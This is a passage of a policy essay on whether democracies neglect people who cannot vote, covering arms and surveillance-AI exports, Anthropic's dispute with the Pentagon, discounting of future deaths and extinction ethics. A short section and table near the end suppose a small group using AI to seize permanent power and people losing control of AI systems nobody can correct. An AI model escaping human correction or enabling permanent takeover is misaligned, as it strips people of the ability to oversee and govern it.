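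Perkins and Neumayer studied these countries' exports of large weapons, such as aircraft, missiles and ships, to developing countries between 1992 and 2004. They examined separately whether an exporter supplied a country at all and what share of its exports it sent there. Their measure of repression runs from 1, where torture is rare and nobody goes to prison for political views, to 5, where torture and political murder are widespread. They adjusted for the buyer's wealth, military strength and wars, and for the distance, trade and any alliance between buyer and exporter. Because weapons take time to arrive, they used conditions from two years before each delivery.

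A country's human rights record made no detectable difference to whether any of the four exporters supplied it. Among the countries that received American weapons, the more abusive ones got a larger share. More autocratic buyers got a larger share of British and French weapons. Only Germany sent more to democracies, and that result disappeared when Perkins and Neumayer compared the most autocratic countries with all the others. When they compared the worst human rights abusers with all other countries, the abusers were more likely to receive American arms.

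Alliances and trade mattered more. Britain, France and the United States were also more willing to supply countries farther away. Perkins and Neumayer had expected this, because weapons sold to a nearby country are more likely to threaten the seller. If that is the reason, these governments understood the danger of exporting weapons and took more care when the weapons might endanger their own voters.

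The political scientist Shannon Blanton had earlier reached a different conclusion about the United States. She found that after the Cold War, countries that abused human rights were less likely to qualify for American arms, but that among countries that did qualify, human rights records didn't affect the amount they received. Her data included small arms, which Perkins and Neumayer could not track. Police and militias often use these weapons for repression, so the United States may have refused rifles to some governments while selling them jets. Perkins and Neumayer also note that Blanton didn't adjust for alliances, trade or military strength.

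We can't tell from either study how much weight the exporters gave to people abroad. An official might approve the sale of a warship to an abusive government because a warship is of little use against protesters, or because the buyer faces a real threat from a neighbor. But the four governments had said that human rights would affect their decisions, and it is hard to find any effect on their exports of large weapons, so by their own standard they seem to have underweighted the rights of people abroad.

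### Arms exports since 2010

More recent figures come from Social Europe's *Arms exports and human rights* (2023), which gives the share of five European countries' major arms exports that went to countries the research institute Freedom House rates "not free".

| Exporter | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 27% | 57% |
| France | 29% | 50% |
| Italy | 3% | 36% |
| Sweden | 4% | 35% |
| Germany | 3% | 26% |

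Part of the rise is due to growth in the number of countries rated "not free" since 2006. Chiara Bonaiuti, who compiled the figures, observes that Germany, Italy and Sweden have stricter export laws than Britain and France, and suggests that such laws can work. That may be true, but countries that worry about arms sales are also more likely to pass strict laws. Italy is also a weak example, because it sent more than two-thirds of its arms exports to "not free" countries in 2018–22, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

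SIPRI found that the eight democracies that exported the most arms in those years supplied 124 countries. Of these, 36 were "not free", which is close to the proportion worldwide, so as a group the eight neither avoided nor favored such governments. Russia and China supplied a disproportionate number of countries that were "not free" or only "partly free". But the United States sells so much more that it sent a larger volume of arms to "not free" countries than Russia and China combined.

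SIPRI notes that these democracies' rules are meant to stop exports of weapons that buyers are likely to use in serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, whatever the type of government, so supplying an autocracy doesn't by itself break any promise they have made. The figures also don't record how buyers used the weapons. They are therefore weaker evidence of neglect than Perkins and Neumayer's results, but they give little sign that exporters have become more careful.

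American policy on human rights in arms sales is easy to change. Guidelines that the Biden administration issued in 2023 gave more weight to the risk that arms would support authoritarian rule, but nobody could enforce them in court. A bill from July 2026 would make human rights and the laws of war core considerations in approving sales. A one-page summary of the bill from Senator Murray's office, *Values in Arms Export Act of 2026* (2026), says that the existing process "has not effectively improved partner conduct".

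### What voters think of the trade

Governments might sell to abusive buyers because voters want the jobs. Researchers have tested this with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

The Loop's *How do French and German voters view arms exports?* summarizes an experiment conducted with 6,617 adults from October 2020 to January 2021. Each person saw six pairs of possible arms deals and picked one from each. The deals differed in nine ways, including the buyer's human rights record, the contract's value and the number of jobs at stake.

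Respondents were about 19 percentage points less likely to choose an arms deal if the buyer had committed severe human rights violations, and 16 points less likely if it was fighting a war of aggression. A very valuable contract raised support by 7 points, while having 5,000 jobs at stake instead of almost none raised it by only 1.5. Between 10% and 15% of respondents seemed to oppose all arms sales on principle.

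*NATO's Strategic Culture(s)* reports a similar experiment with about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. It also found that moral considerations counted most in all five countries.

It was easy for respondents to be generous in the survey because none of them would lose a job by rejecting a deal. The few who work in arms factories would presumably care more about the jobs than the average respondent did. Still, if most voters wanted these sales, we would expect the contract's value and the jobs to influence respondents more than they did.

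Politicians don't seem to be more hard-headed than the public about arms sales. In *Trading Arms, Trading Values?* (2026), Tobias Risse and Christoph Valentin Steinert ran four survey experiments with citizens and members of parliament in Britain and Germany. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed*, the politicians weighed human rights against the benefits of a sale much as citizens did. Both groups tended to oppose sales to abusive states even when the benefits were high. The researchers say their findings therefore can't explain why buyers' human rights records matter so little in practice.

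A likelier explanation is that few people vote on the issue. Workers whose employer loses an order may switch parties over it, but a voter who disapproves of a sale to Saudi Arabia will usually choose a party for its policy on taxes or health care. Governments also prefer to avoid publicity for controversial sales. The murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 made that harder for a while, and protests followed in several exporting countries. Germany stopped deliveries to Saudi Arabia, while Britain and France continued. Germans were also more skeptical than the French in the 2020–21 experiment, rating 59% of the deals below the middle of the scale, compared with 49%.

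Voters probably do care about strangers, but officials can ignore most of that concern with little political risk, so it is a poor substitute for the votes those strangers lack.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and the British courts

Law could protect people abroad even when voters aren't paying attention. The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, requires member states to assess the risks of an export before authorizing it. Chatham House's *The Arms Trade Treaty and Human Security* (2015) notes that before the treaty, many states could buy and stockpile weapons without comprehensive controls.

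Article 6 of the treaty forbids a sale if the exporting government knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, such as attacks aimed at civilians. If Article 6 doesn't apply, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the weapons could contribute to serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, and whether any precautions would reduce the danger. The government must refuse the sale if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty doesn't define "overriding", and GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, found that exporting states carry out this assessment in many different ways.

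Article 7 is demanding on paper because it does not list jobs or profits among the things a government may weigh against the risk. A large enough danger to foreigners therefore rules out a sale, however much money it would bring in. But the government that licenses the sale also decides how large the danger is.

British courts considered the legality of arms exports to Saudi Arabia after a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in 2015. British rules forbade exports if there was a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the weapons in a serious violation of humanitarian law. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, argued that the coalition's air strikes on civilians had already made the risk clear. The High Court rejected the group's claim in 2017. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled in the group's favor because ministers had not tried to determine whether past strikes had broken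 the law, which they needed to do to judge the risk of future violations sensibly.

The government stopped granting new licenses for weapons that could be used in Yemen and redid its earlier decisions with the missing step included. In July 2020 it said that any violations had been "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing. The campaigners sued again, and the High Court rejected their claim in 2023.

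The Court of Appeal's ruling held up new licenses for about a year. The judges required ministers to consider the harm to Yemenis, but let them decide how serious it was and whether it made the sales too dangerous. A government that gave Yemenis very little weight could meet that requirement by documenting its decisions better.

The treaty also leaves out much of the arms trade. According to Impakter, eight of the 25 largest exporters in 2020, including the United States, Russia and India, were outside it. Those eight accounted for 62% of recorded exports.

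### The argument that another seller would step in

Governments often defend a sale by saying that if they refuse, someone else will supply the weapons. Suppose a sale would bring the exporting country $100 million and do $500 million of harm abroad, none of it to the exporter's own voters. If no other country could replace the weapons, the threshold formula implies that refusing would be worthwhile for any government that gave foreigners a weight above 20%. If another seller might step in, the threshold is higher, because refusing prevents less harm on average but the exporter still loses the $100 million.

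| Chance that another seller steps in | Harm that refusing prevents, on average | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 million | 20% |
| 50% | $250 million | 40% |
| 80% | $100 million | 100% |
| 90% | $50 million | 200% |

At an 80% chance of replacement, even a government that counted foreigners equally would be indifferent between selling and refusing, and at 90% it would sell. The defense is therefore good when replacement is nearly certain, but much weaker when the chance is 50%.

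A buyer's chance of finding another supplier depends on the seller and the weapon. SIPRI (2026) calculates that the United States supplied 42% of the world's major arms exports in 2021–25. The next largest exporters were France (9.8%), Russia (6.8%), Germany (5.7%) and China (5.6%), according to Al Defaiya's *SIPRI* (2026). No other country could quickly replace American supplies on that scale, though one might well fill a single order. Saudi Arabia took 12% of American arms exports in those years, according to Global Issues' *Global Arms Flow Jump Nearly 10 per cent as European Demand Soars* (2026). It already flies American aircraft that need American parts, so it could not switch to Chinese jets in a month. A country that sells rifles has less influence, because many others make them.

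The Arms Trade Treaty was close to a joint ban by exporters. The United States signed it in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not join, which counts against the idea that American officials were only waiting for other exporters to stop too.

But they had some reason to doubt that others would. Russia never signed the treaty. China joined in 2020, but Bromund and Mosley (2023), in *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, argue that it joined to win praise and never intended to change its behavior. They write that China has since repeatedly armed governments that used its weapons to commit crimes against humanity.

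The argument is weaker between allies. Britain, France and Germany all belong to the treaty, and in 2018 they could have tried to agree to stop supplying arms to Saudi Arabia. When Germany stopped alone, Britain and France could each still say that refusing would achieve little. Voters seem to find this reasoning slightly persuasive. In the French and German experiment, human rights violations reduced support for a deal, but the drop was about 14% smaller if a rival power was already arming the same buyer.

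### Trade in facial recognition

Surveillance systems are harder to track than fighter jets because customs statistics have no category for AI. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) therefore compiled their own record of deals. They started with the sources of a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies it mentioned and of nearly 2,900 other surveillance AI firms. A program picked out possible deals, and a person checked each one. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. Chinese companies made the most sales, with 250 deals, followed by American companies with 215.

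Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as lasers, because countries that trade heavily in surveillance AI may trade heavily in everything. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to established democracies, after allowing for its sales of other technology. Chinese foreign aid didn't explain the difference.

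The American figure was close to zero, so American companies seem to have treated surveillance AI like any other advanced product, neither seeking out repressive governments nor avoiding them. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the true difference could be about 15 points in either direction. In absolute terms, the average autocracy or weak democracy in the data made 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while the average established democracy made 1.6 with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones.

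The timing of the Chinese deals suggests that some buyers wanted the technology to deal with unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years with more protests and other unrest. They were not already buying more before the unrest, and they did not buy more lasers or robots during it. Established democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons rose in the same years.

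Elections also became less fair in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest. Of 21 countries that bought an above-average number in those periods, one later became an established democracy, compared with five of 23 that bought fewer. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the cameras caused this. A ruler tightening control may buy cameras and rig elections as part of the same plan. The association with worse elections was about as large for American systems, but the estimate was less certain.

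These results support the reply that autocracies do no better than democracies, because China's exports, unlike American ones, lean toward repressive buyers. They are weaker evidence of how much weight Americans give to foreign protesters, because the data cover companies' sales, most of which needed no decision by an elected official. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced voluntary limits: IBM refused certain types of regime, Microsoft refused police departments, and Google refused all governments. American companies may be less willing than Chinese ones to publicize a sale to an autocrat, in which case the data understate American sales to autocracies.

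### Spyware and European export rules

Democracies are prominent in the trade in spyware, which secretly takes over a person's phone. Israel's defense ministry, which licenses spyware exports, allowed the Israeli company NSO Group to sell Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists and activists. Pegasus can read messages and switch on the phone's microphone. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist. The department said NSO's customers had targeted embassy workers as well as journalists and activists, so concern for foreigners may not have been its only motive.

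The European Union controls exports of surveillance technology through its rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the 2021 version, companies need a license to export listed items, including tools that deliver spyware or intercept mobile phone calls. A member state can also require a license for an unlisted surveillance tool by warning the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a danger through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license.

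The provision for unlisted tools covers only items designed for covert surveillance. That description fits spyware better than facial recognition cameras in plain view. Each member state also issues its own licenses, so the country whose company would profit from a sale judges the risk to people abroad. In 2022 Greek officials acknowledged licensing exports of the spyware Predator to Madagascar, whose government has a history of repression.

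The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not fill this gap. Article 5 bans companies from placing certain kinds of AI system on the market, putting them into service or using them. The ban covers systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. But the Act defines both placing on the market and putting into service as supplying a system inside the Union, so neither would cover a French company that developed scraping software and sold it only to a police force in Central Asia. The company would probably break the law if it ran the software itself to build the database, because that would count as use.

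The EU AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person, but lets companies sell the systems. Systems for the European market have to meet safety requirements for high-risk AI, but companies can export the same product to a foreign police force without meeting them. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly postponed deadlines and simplified paperwork. It is unclear whether any later change covers exports.

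The EU's domestic rules show that it understands the danger. It can defend leaving out exports because product laws normally protect the market they govern and leave other markets to other governments. That approach is reasonable for household appliances, but less reasonable when the foreign government is the buyer and its own people are at risk. The EU already makes an exception for equipment whose only practical use is torture or execution, which it bans from export wherever the buyer is. It could do the same for AI systems that it considers too dangerous for Europeans.

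### Anthropic's limits on military use

A company can also set limits that its government doesn't want. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use in all legal scenarios, according to Fortune (2026). Talks failed, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company.

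The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk led to two court cases. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on October 13 the company asked for a rehearing. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

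Anthropic's surveillance limit covered only domestic surveillance, so it left out most of the world's people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", but that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". This difference could reflect the law, the company's strategy or the weight it gives to foreigners.

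American law gives foreigners abroad less protection from surveillance than it gives Americans. The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches generally doesn't cover them, and intelligence agencies can collect their messages without the individual warrants they would usually need for Americans. Amodei argued that the law allows too much surveillance of Americans. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of their movements and web browsing without a warrant, and said the law had not caught up with AI. Yet he accepted any lawful surveillance of foreigners, whom the law protects less.

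Strategy is a better explanation, because foreign intelligence is part of the Pentagon's core work. A limit on it would have hampered the military far more and had almost no chance of success. Amodei describes his exceptions as narrow and says that, as far as the company knows, they had not slowed the military's use of its models. He also sees American intelligence as a defense against autocracies. It can protect foreigners too, for example by warning Ukraine of an attack.

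Someone who cares equally about foreigners could still defend a special rule for domestic surveillance. A government that can watch all its own citizens can find and punish its opponents, and may eventually escape the voters' control. The US government has much less power over people in Ghana. But Amodei also warns that AI can assemble scattered data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", a danger that doesn't depend on nationality. American officials could build such a picture of a journalist in Accra and pass it to a government that does have power over her.

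Anthropic could have proposed a compromise by asking the Pentagon not to compile mass profiles of foreigners who had no connection to any threat, which would have left most spying untouched. It may have thought even this had no chance of success, or it may have given these people less weight. The public statement is consistent with both explanations. Amodei's examples mention only Americans, so it is also unclear whether "domestic" was meant to cover immigrants living in the United States.

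The Pentagon's refusal is poor evidence of how much weight it gives to foreigners, because the surveillance limit it rejected would have protected Americans, including voters. It said it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", and it was probably defending its own authority against restrictions by contractors.

Amodei says Anthropic had already lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He presents this as a way to defend America's lead in AI, so it resembles the exporters' reluctance to arm countries near their own.

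The weapons limit does more to protect people abroad, because it applies wherever the weapon is used and American forces do most of their fighting overseas. Amodei's main reason for the limit is that today's AI isn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He writes that the company won't knowingly provide a product that endangers "America's warfighters and civilians". It isn't clear whether he means only American civilians, but a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians endangers both armies and everyone living nearby.

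That protection may not last. Amodei says fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Engineers will probably find it easier to teach a weapon to recognize American troops, who can carry transmitters, than to distinguish foreign fighters from civilians. Once the weapon is safe for the troops, the safety of foreign civilians will depend on whether the company and the Pentagon are willing to wait until it can recognize them too.

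## People not yet born

Elected governments may neglect the future because voters are impatient, because politicians leave office before the benefits arrive, or because some of the people affected haven't been born and so can't vote. Only the last reason is specific to future people. Impatience and short terms also hurt living voters, who will grow old under the policies they choose.

In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) calls democracy's bias toward present generations "presentism" and separates it from ordinary short-sightedness. Suppose a 40-year-old votes against a tax that would pay for her own care at 80. Someone might change her mind by showing that she would gain in the end. That argument doesn't work for a tax that would benefit people born in 2100, because the people who would pay it are not the people who would benefit.

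Democracies' bias toward the present comes partly from an attractive idea that defenders of democracy have long held, that people are the best judges of the laws they live under. Representatives should therefore listen to the people, but they can only listen to people who exist. Extending the vote to more groups doesn't solve this, which is why some countries have tried commissioners for future generations instead. Thompson also sees a virtue in this bias, since a democracy is less likely than other systems to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant utopia.

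### Whether voters reward prevention

The best-known evidence that voters are short-sighted comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on the vote.

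Preparedness was still a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all, after allowing for projects wearing out and for what the money could have earned elsewhere. These are averages, so an extra dollar would probably prevent somewhat less damage. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

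It is less clear that impatience explains the result. Voters responded about as much to relief paid over the three years before an election as to relief paid in the final year, so they don't seem to have forgotten the earlier payments. They also rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not money for public work such as clearing debris.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, a strong majority preferred prevention. Ballot measures to fund or require prevention were as likely to pass as other measures, which suggests that respondents weren't just giving the answer that sounded responsible.

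Both studies can be right. Floods that levees prevent don't make the news, so voters who value prevention may never learn whom to credit for it. The same problem applies to safety tests that stop dangerous AI releases. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

Voters may also doubt that politicians will keep long-term promises. In an experiment described in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) asked people about a reform of Social Security, the American public pension, that would raise taxes and trim benefits now to avoid larger tax increases and cuts later. Support was nearly 20 percent higher when the funding crisis was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. But the difference appeared only among people with little trust in government,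 and it shrank when the researchers called the reform a "simple matter of bookkeeping". They found little sign that respondents cared less about the distant future or worried about dying before the benefits came.

These results suggest that voters are less impatient than commonly thought. But they provide little evidence about whether voters care about people born in 2150, because a levee or a pension reform mostly benefits people already alive.

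### Whether short terms make politicians short-sighted

If elections shorten politicians' horizons, the effect should be strongest just before a vote. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) tested this in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* by asking more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada how to deal with a crumbling bridge. A quick repair would last 10 years, while a new bridge would last at least 60 but take five years to build and cause traffic jams in the meantime.

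There was no evidence that politicians close to an election were more likely to choose the quick repair over the new bridge. Their beliefs about voters mattered more. Those who thought voters focused on the long term were more willing to build the new bridge, but more politicians leaned toward thinking voters focused on the short term (48%) than on the long term (35%). The choice was hypothetical and couldn't affect anyone's re-election, so real decisions may be more short-sighted. Still, if politicians underestimate voters' patience, they may avoid long-term projects that voters would have accepted.

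Governments sometimes make long-term investments. Canada, for example, raised pension contributions from under 6% of covered earnings in the mid-1990s to 9.9% by 2003, partly to build up a fund for later retirees. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs studied pension policy in four countries and identified three conditions for such investments. Leaders need to feel safe from punishment at the next election, to be able to predict that the investment will pay off, and to have institutions that can get interest groups to accept a cost now for a gain later, when those groups would rather take money from each other.

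*Institutions, Climate Change, and the Foundations of Long-term Policymaking* (2021) argues that proportional representation puts politicians at less risk of losing elections, which lets them impose the short-term costs of climate policy.

For AI, the biggest obstacle is probably prediction. Actuaries can estimate how many people will turn 65 in 2050, but nobody has a comparable forecast of the effects of an AI model released this year. Even an accurate forecast may not be enough to make politicians act. In a lecture on long-term governance, the policy scholar Jonathan Boston pointed out that Americans had known for years that Social Security's main trust fund would run out around 2033, and that politicians had kept putting off a solution.

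### What discounting does to a future death

A government that wants to protect future people still has to compare their losses with costs today. Analysts usually do this with a discount rate. At a yearly rate of r, a loss of N that happens t years from now counts as

N / (1 + r)^t

This makes little difference over five years and an enormous one over a century.

| Discount rate | What a million deaths in 100 years count as | Years until a million deaths count as one |
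|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | Never |
| 1% | 370,000 | 1,388 |
| 2% | 138,000 | 698 |
| 3% | 52,000 | 467 |
| 7% | 1,150 | 204 |

Suppose safety tests costing $10 billion would cut the chance of an AI disaster in 2126 by one percentage point, and that the disaster would kill a million people. The tests would save 10,000 lives on average. If an agency values each life at $10 million, the benefit is $100 billion before discounting. It falls to $13.8 billion at an annual discount rate of 2%, $5.2 billion at 3% and $115 million at 7%. The agency would therefore require the tests at 2% and reject them at 3%, even though its estimate of the risk is the same.

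### Discounting money and discounting people

Whether a discount rate underweights future people depends on the reason for it. Economists often build the rate from three numbers:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. δ is the rate at which the analyst discounts people's welfare simply because it comes later.

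If g is 2% and η is 1, growth alone gives a discount rate of 2%. After 35 years people are twice as rich, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to them. That is a good reason to discount money but not deaths, because dying at 30 is no less bad for someone who is rich. Agencies that convert lives into dollars can partly correct for this by raising the dollar value they assign to a life as incomes grow. If that value rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%, a million deaths a century from now count as about 377,000 deaths today instead of 52,000.

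Uncertainty can justify some discounting too. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that something else will wipe out the people a policy would have saved, a million lives saved a century from now should count as about 905,000. But uncertainty about the right rate lowers the effective rate. Suppose 1% and 7% are equally likely to be correct. The average of the two results in the table is about 185,000 deaths, which is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.7%, well below the 4% average of the two rates. This is one argument for a rate that declines over time, like the one the EPA used in its 2023 carbon estimates.

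Discounting welfare itself is harder to defend. The economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928. If δ is 3%, a death in 2126 counts about 5% as much as a death today. By the same rule, officials in 1926 would have been right to save one person then even if 19 people would die today as a result.

Defenders of a positive δ, which discounts the welfare of future people, reply that without it, tiny gains for countless future people could justify almost any sacrifice by the living. That is a real problem, but a limit on how much anyone must sacrifice would solve it more directly. Discounting welfare also gives less weight to future harms that the living could prevent with very little sacrifice.

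### The non-identity problem

Future people also differ from foreigners because today's decisions affect which people will be born. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored the implications of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Suppose a government can choose strict or lax rules for AI. The lax rules would make people richer for several generations but leave the people of 2200 with little freedom, though their lives would still be worth living. Each of those people would exist only because a particular egg and sperm met, and a small change in timing would have produced someone else. Rules that change where people work, whom they marry and when they have children will eventually change who is born. By 2200, there may be nobody alive who would also have existed under the strict rules.

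This makes it hard to say whom the lax rules wronged:

1. A choice wrongs a person only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Under the strict rules, the people of 2200 would never have existed.
3. Their lives are worth living, so the lax rules didn't leave them worse off than if they had never existed.
4. So the lax rules wronged none of them.

Most people find the conclusion hard to believe, and they usually reject the first step. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, an outcome is worse when the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. We can then object to the lax rules without identifying anyone they make worse off.

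Other philosophers appeal to rights. A child born into slavery might never have existed without it, and might be glad to be alive, but the slaveholder still wrongs that child. Similarly, a government could wrong the people of 2200 by helping to take away their freedom, even if they owe their existence to its policy.

Nobody knows which countries future people will belong to. Thompson points out that a democracy's future citizens are just as likely to descend from people who now live elsewhere as from its current citizens. A government therefore has less reason to put its own citizens first the further ahead it looks.

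### Whether extinction wrongs people who are never born

Extinction would prevent later generations from existing. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second ends the human future.

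The obvious objection is that people who never exist can't have a complaint. In Bowman's volume, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius explores this objection by imagining that every possible future person has a guardian angel who votes in that person's interests. Each vote's weight equals what the person stands to gain or lose.

If existing can be better for a person than never existing, the angels of people with good lives would vote against extinction and could outvote the living. But they would also prefer a world of 200 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit of welfare each, to a world of 1 billion people at 100 units each, because the total is twice as large. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

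If existing can't be better or worse than never existing, people who would live in only one of the two outcomes have nothing at stake in the choice between them. Only the interests of people who exist either way then count. When the choice is between extinction and survival, those are the people already alive.

How bad extinction would be depends heavily on how much future people count. Suppose that without extinction, 100 million people would be born every year for a million years. That is 100 trillion lives, or about 12,500 for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive now. Someone who counts those lives in full will think the lost future matters far more than the deaths. Someone who discounts future welfare at 3% a year will count the 100 trillion lives the same as about 3.3 billion present ones, which is less than the current population. Someone who thinks preventing a life wrongs nobody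 will count only the deaths and whatever else the living lose.

### Which AI risks depend on these answers

On all these views, an AI disaster that killed everyone would be terrible, because it would kill the 8 billion people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more on prevention relies only on those deaths, so it doesn't depend on solving either puzzle.

| AI outcome | Harm to people alive today | What depends on the philosophy |
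|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within decades | Death | Whether losing later generations makes it worse |
| A small group uses AI to take power permanently | Decades without a say | Whether it also wrongs people born centuries later |
| People survive but lose control of AI | Decades without a say | Whether it also wrongs people born centuries later |
| Damage first appears after 2200 | None | Whether it wrongs anyone |
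| People choose to have fewer children until there are none | Possibly a lonely old age | Most of the case against it |

A child born in 2026 will turn 74 in 2100. If a small group used AI to take permanent control of the child's country in 2040, it would harm that child. The child can't vote on what governments now decide about AI but will exist whatever they decide, so identifying the victim doesn't require a theory of personal identity.

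The likelihood of such permanent control is uncertain. Goldstein and Salib doubt some of the arguments for "value lock-in", in which early choices fix a society's values forever. They note that a leading version assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic power, and they think elections usually help societies correct their mistakes. That is a fair reason to think lock-in less likely, but a ruler with that much power could ignore or abolish elections, so voters would have to prevent lock-in before it happened.

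Preventing permanent rule by a few people, or by AI systems that nobody can correct, also doesn't require anyone to guess what future people will want. Critics of long-term policy often say we can't know this. Thompson agrees that we can't know much about it, but he argues that this uncertainty is a reason to protect future people's ability to decide for themselves. Permanent rule of either kind would take that ability away.

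### Reasons to give the future less weight

Future people may be much richer than we are. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the average person in 2126 will consume about seven times as much as the average person today. Asking today's poor to sacrifice for them would be a bit like taxing cleaners to help surgeons. But wealth can't compensate for every loss. Thompson gives the example of irreversible environmental damage, and adds that political institutions can be very hard to repair once citizens lose confidence in them. The growth forecast also assumes that nothing goes badly wrong, so the victims of an AI disaster that wrecked the economy wouldn't be rich.

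Caution can also do harm. Suppose an AI system would speed up medical research enough to save a million lives a year, so a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. If we also count later generations, a much smaller reduction is enough.

Sick people and people not yet born have different interests. Whether a cure arrives in 2030 or 2031 matters a great deal to a cancer patient but hardly at all to someone born in 2150. Many sick people are foreigners or children, so a long delay in building the AI system can also harm people without a vote. Never building it would be worse for future people than a delay, because they too would lose its benefits.

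Parents give future people some representation. A voter who wants a newborn child to have a good life has reason to care about the rest of this century, and most of the AI dangers that experts discuss would arrive well before it ends. Thompson accepts that these family ties matter but thinks they weaken with each generation, while many policies have their largest effects a century or more later.

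In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber put a version of Parfit's comparison to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they generally didn't see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More respondents saw it as uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that survival would lead to an extremely good future. People seem to think first of the immediate victims, and to give later generations more weight when prompted.

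Polls that ask whether AI might end humanity don't clearly show how much respondents care about future people, because those who are worried may be thinking of their own deaths. A pollster could test this more directly by asking how many years of slower medical progress respondents would accept to prevent a disaster in 2150.

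## Residents without a vote

Unlike people who will be born in 2150, a 12-year-old in California or an asylum seeker in Rotterdam can object today to an AI system that harms them. But neither can vote against the politicians who allowed it.

Nearly three in ten people living in the United States have no vote. The rough figures below come from the Census Bureau and, for people with convictions, the Sentencing Project, a research organization. Some people belong to more than one group.

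| Group | Number | How they can get the vote | A legal protection | A gap in protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 73 million | Turning 18, if they are citizens | Websites need a parent's consent to collect data from children under 13 | The rule doesn't cover teenagers |
| Noncitizens | 23 million | Becoming citizens, if they qualify | The Constitution guarantees them due process | The federal Privacy Act covers only citizens and permanent residents |
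| Citizens with felony convictions | 4 million | Depends on the state | The Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment | Prisoners have no right to privacy in their cells |

The Netherlands has about 18 million people, including some 3.3 million children and 1.6 million foreign nationals. Foreign nationals can't vote for the national parliament, but they can vote in local elections, EU citizens immediately and others after five years. Dutch prisoners keep the vote unless a judge removes it for certain serious crimes.

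### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps working parents pay for childcare. It pays in advance and checks the amounts later. In 2013 journalists revealed that gangs had been bringing people from Bulgaria to register an address, claim benefits and leave. Politicians demanded tougher action against fraud.
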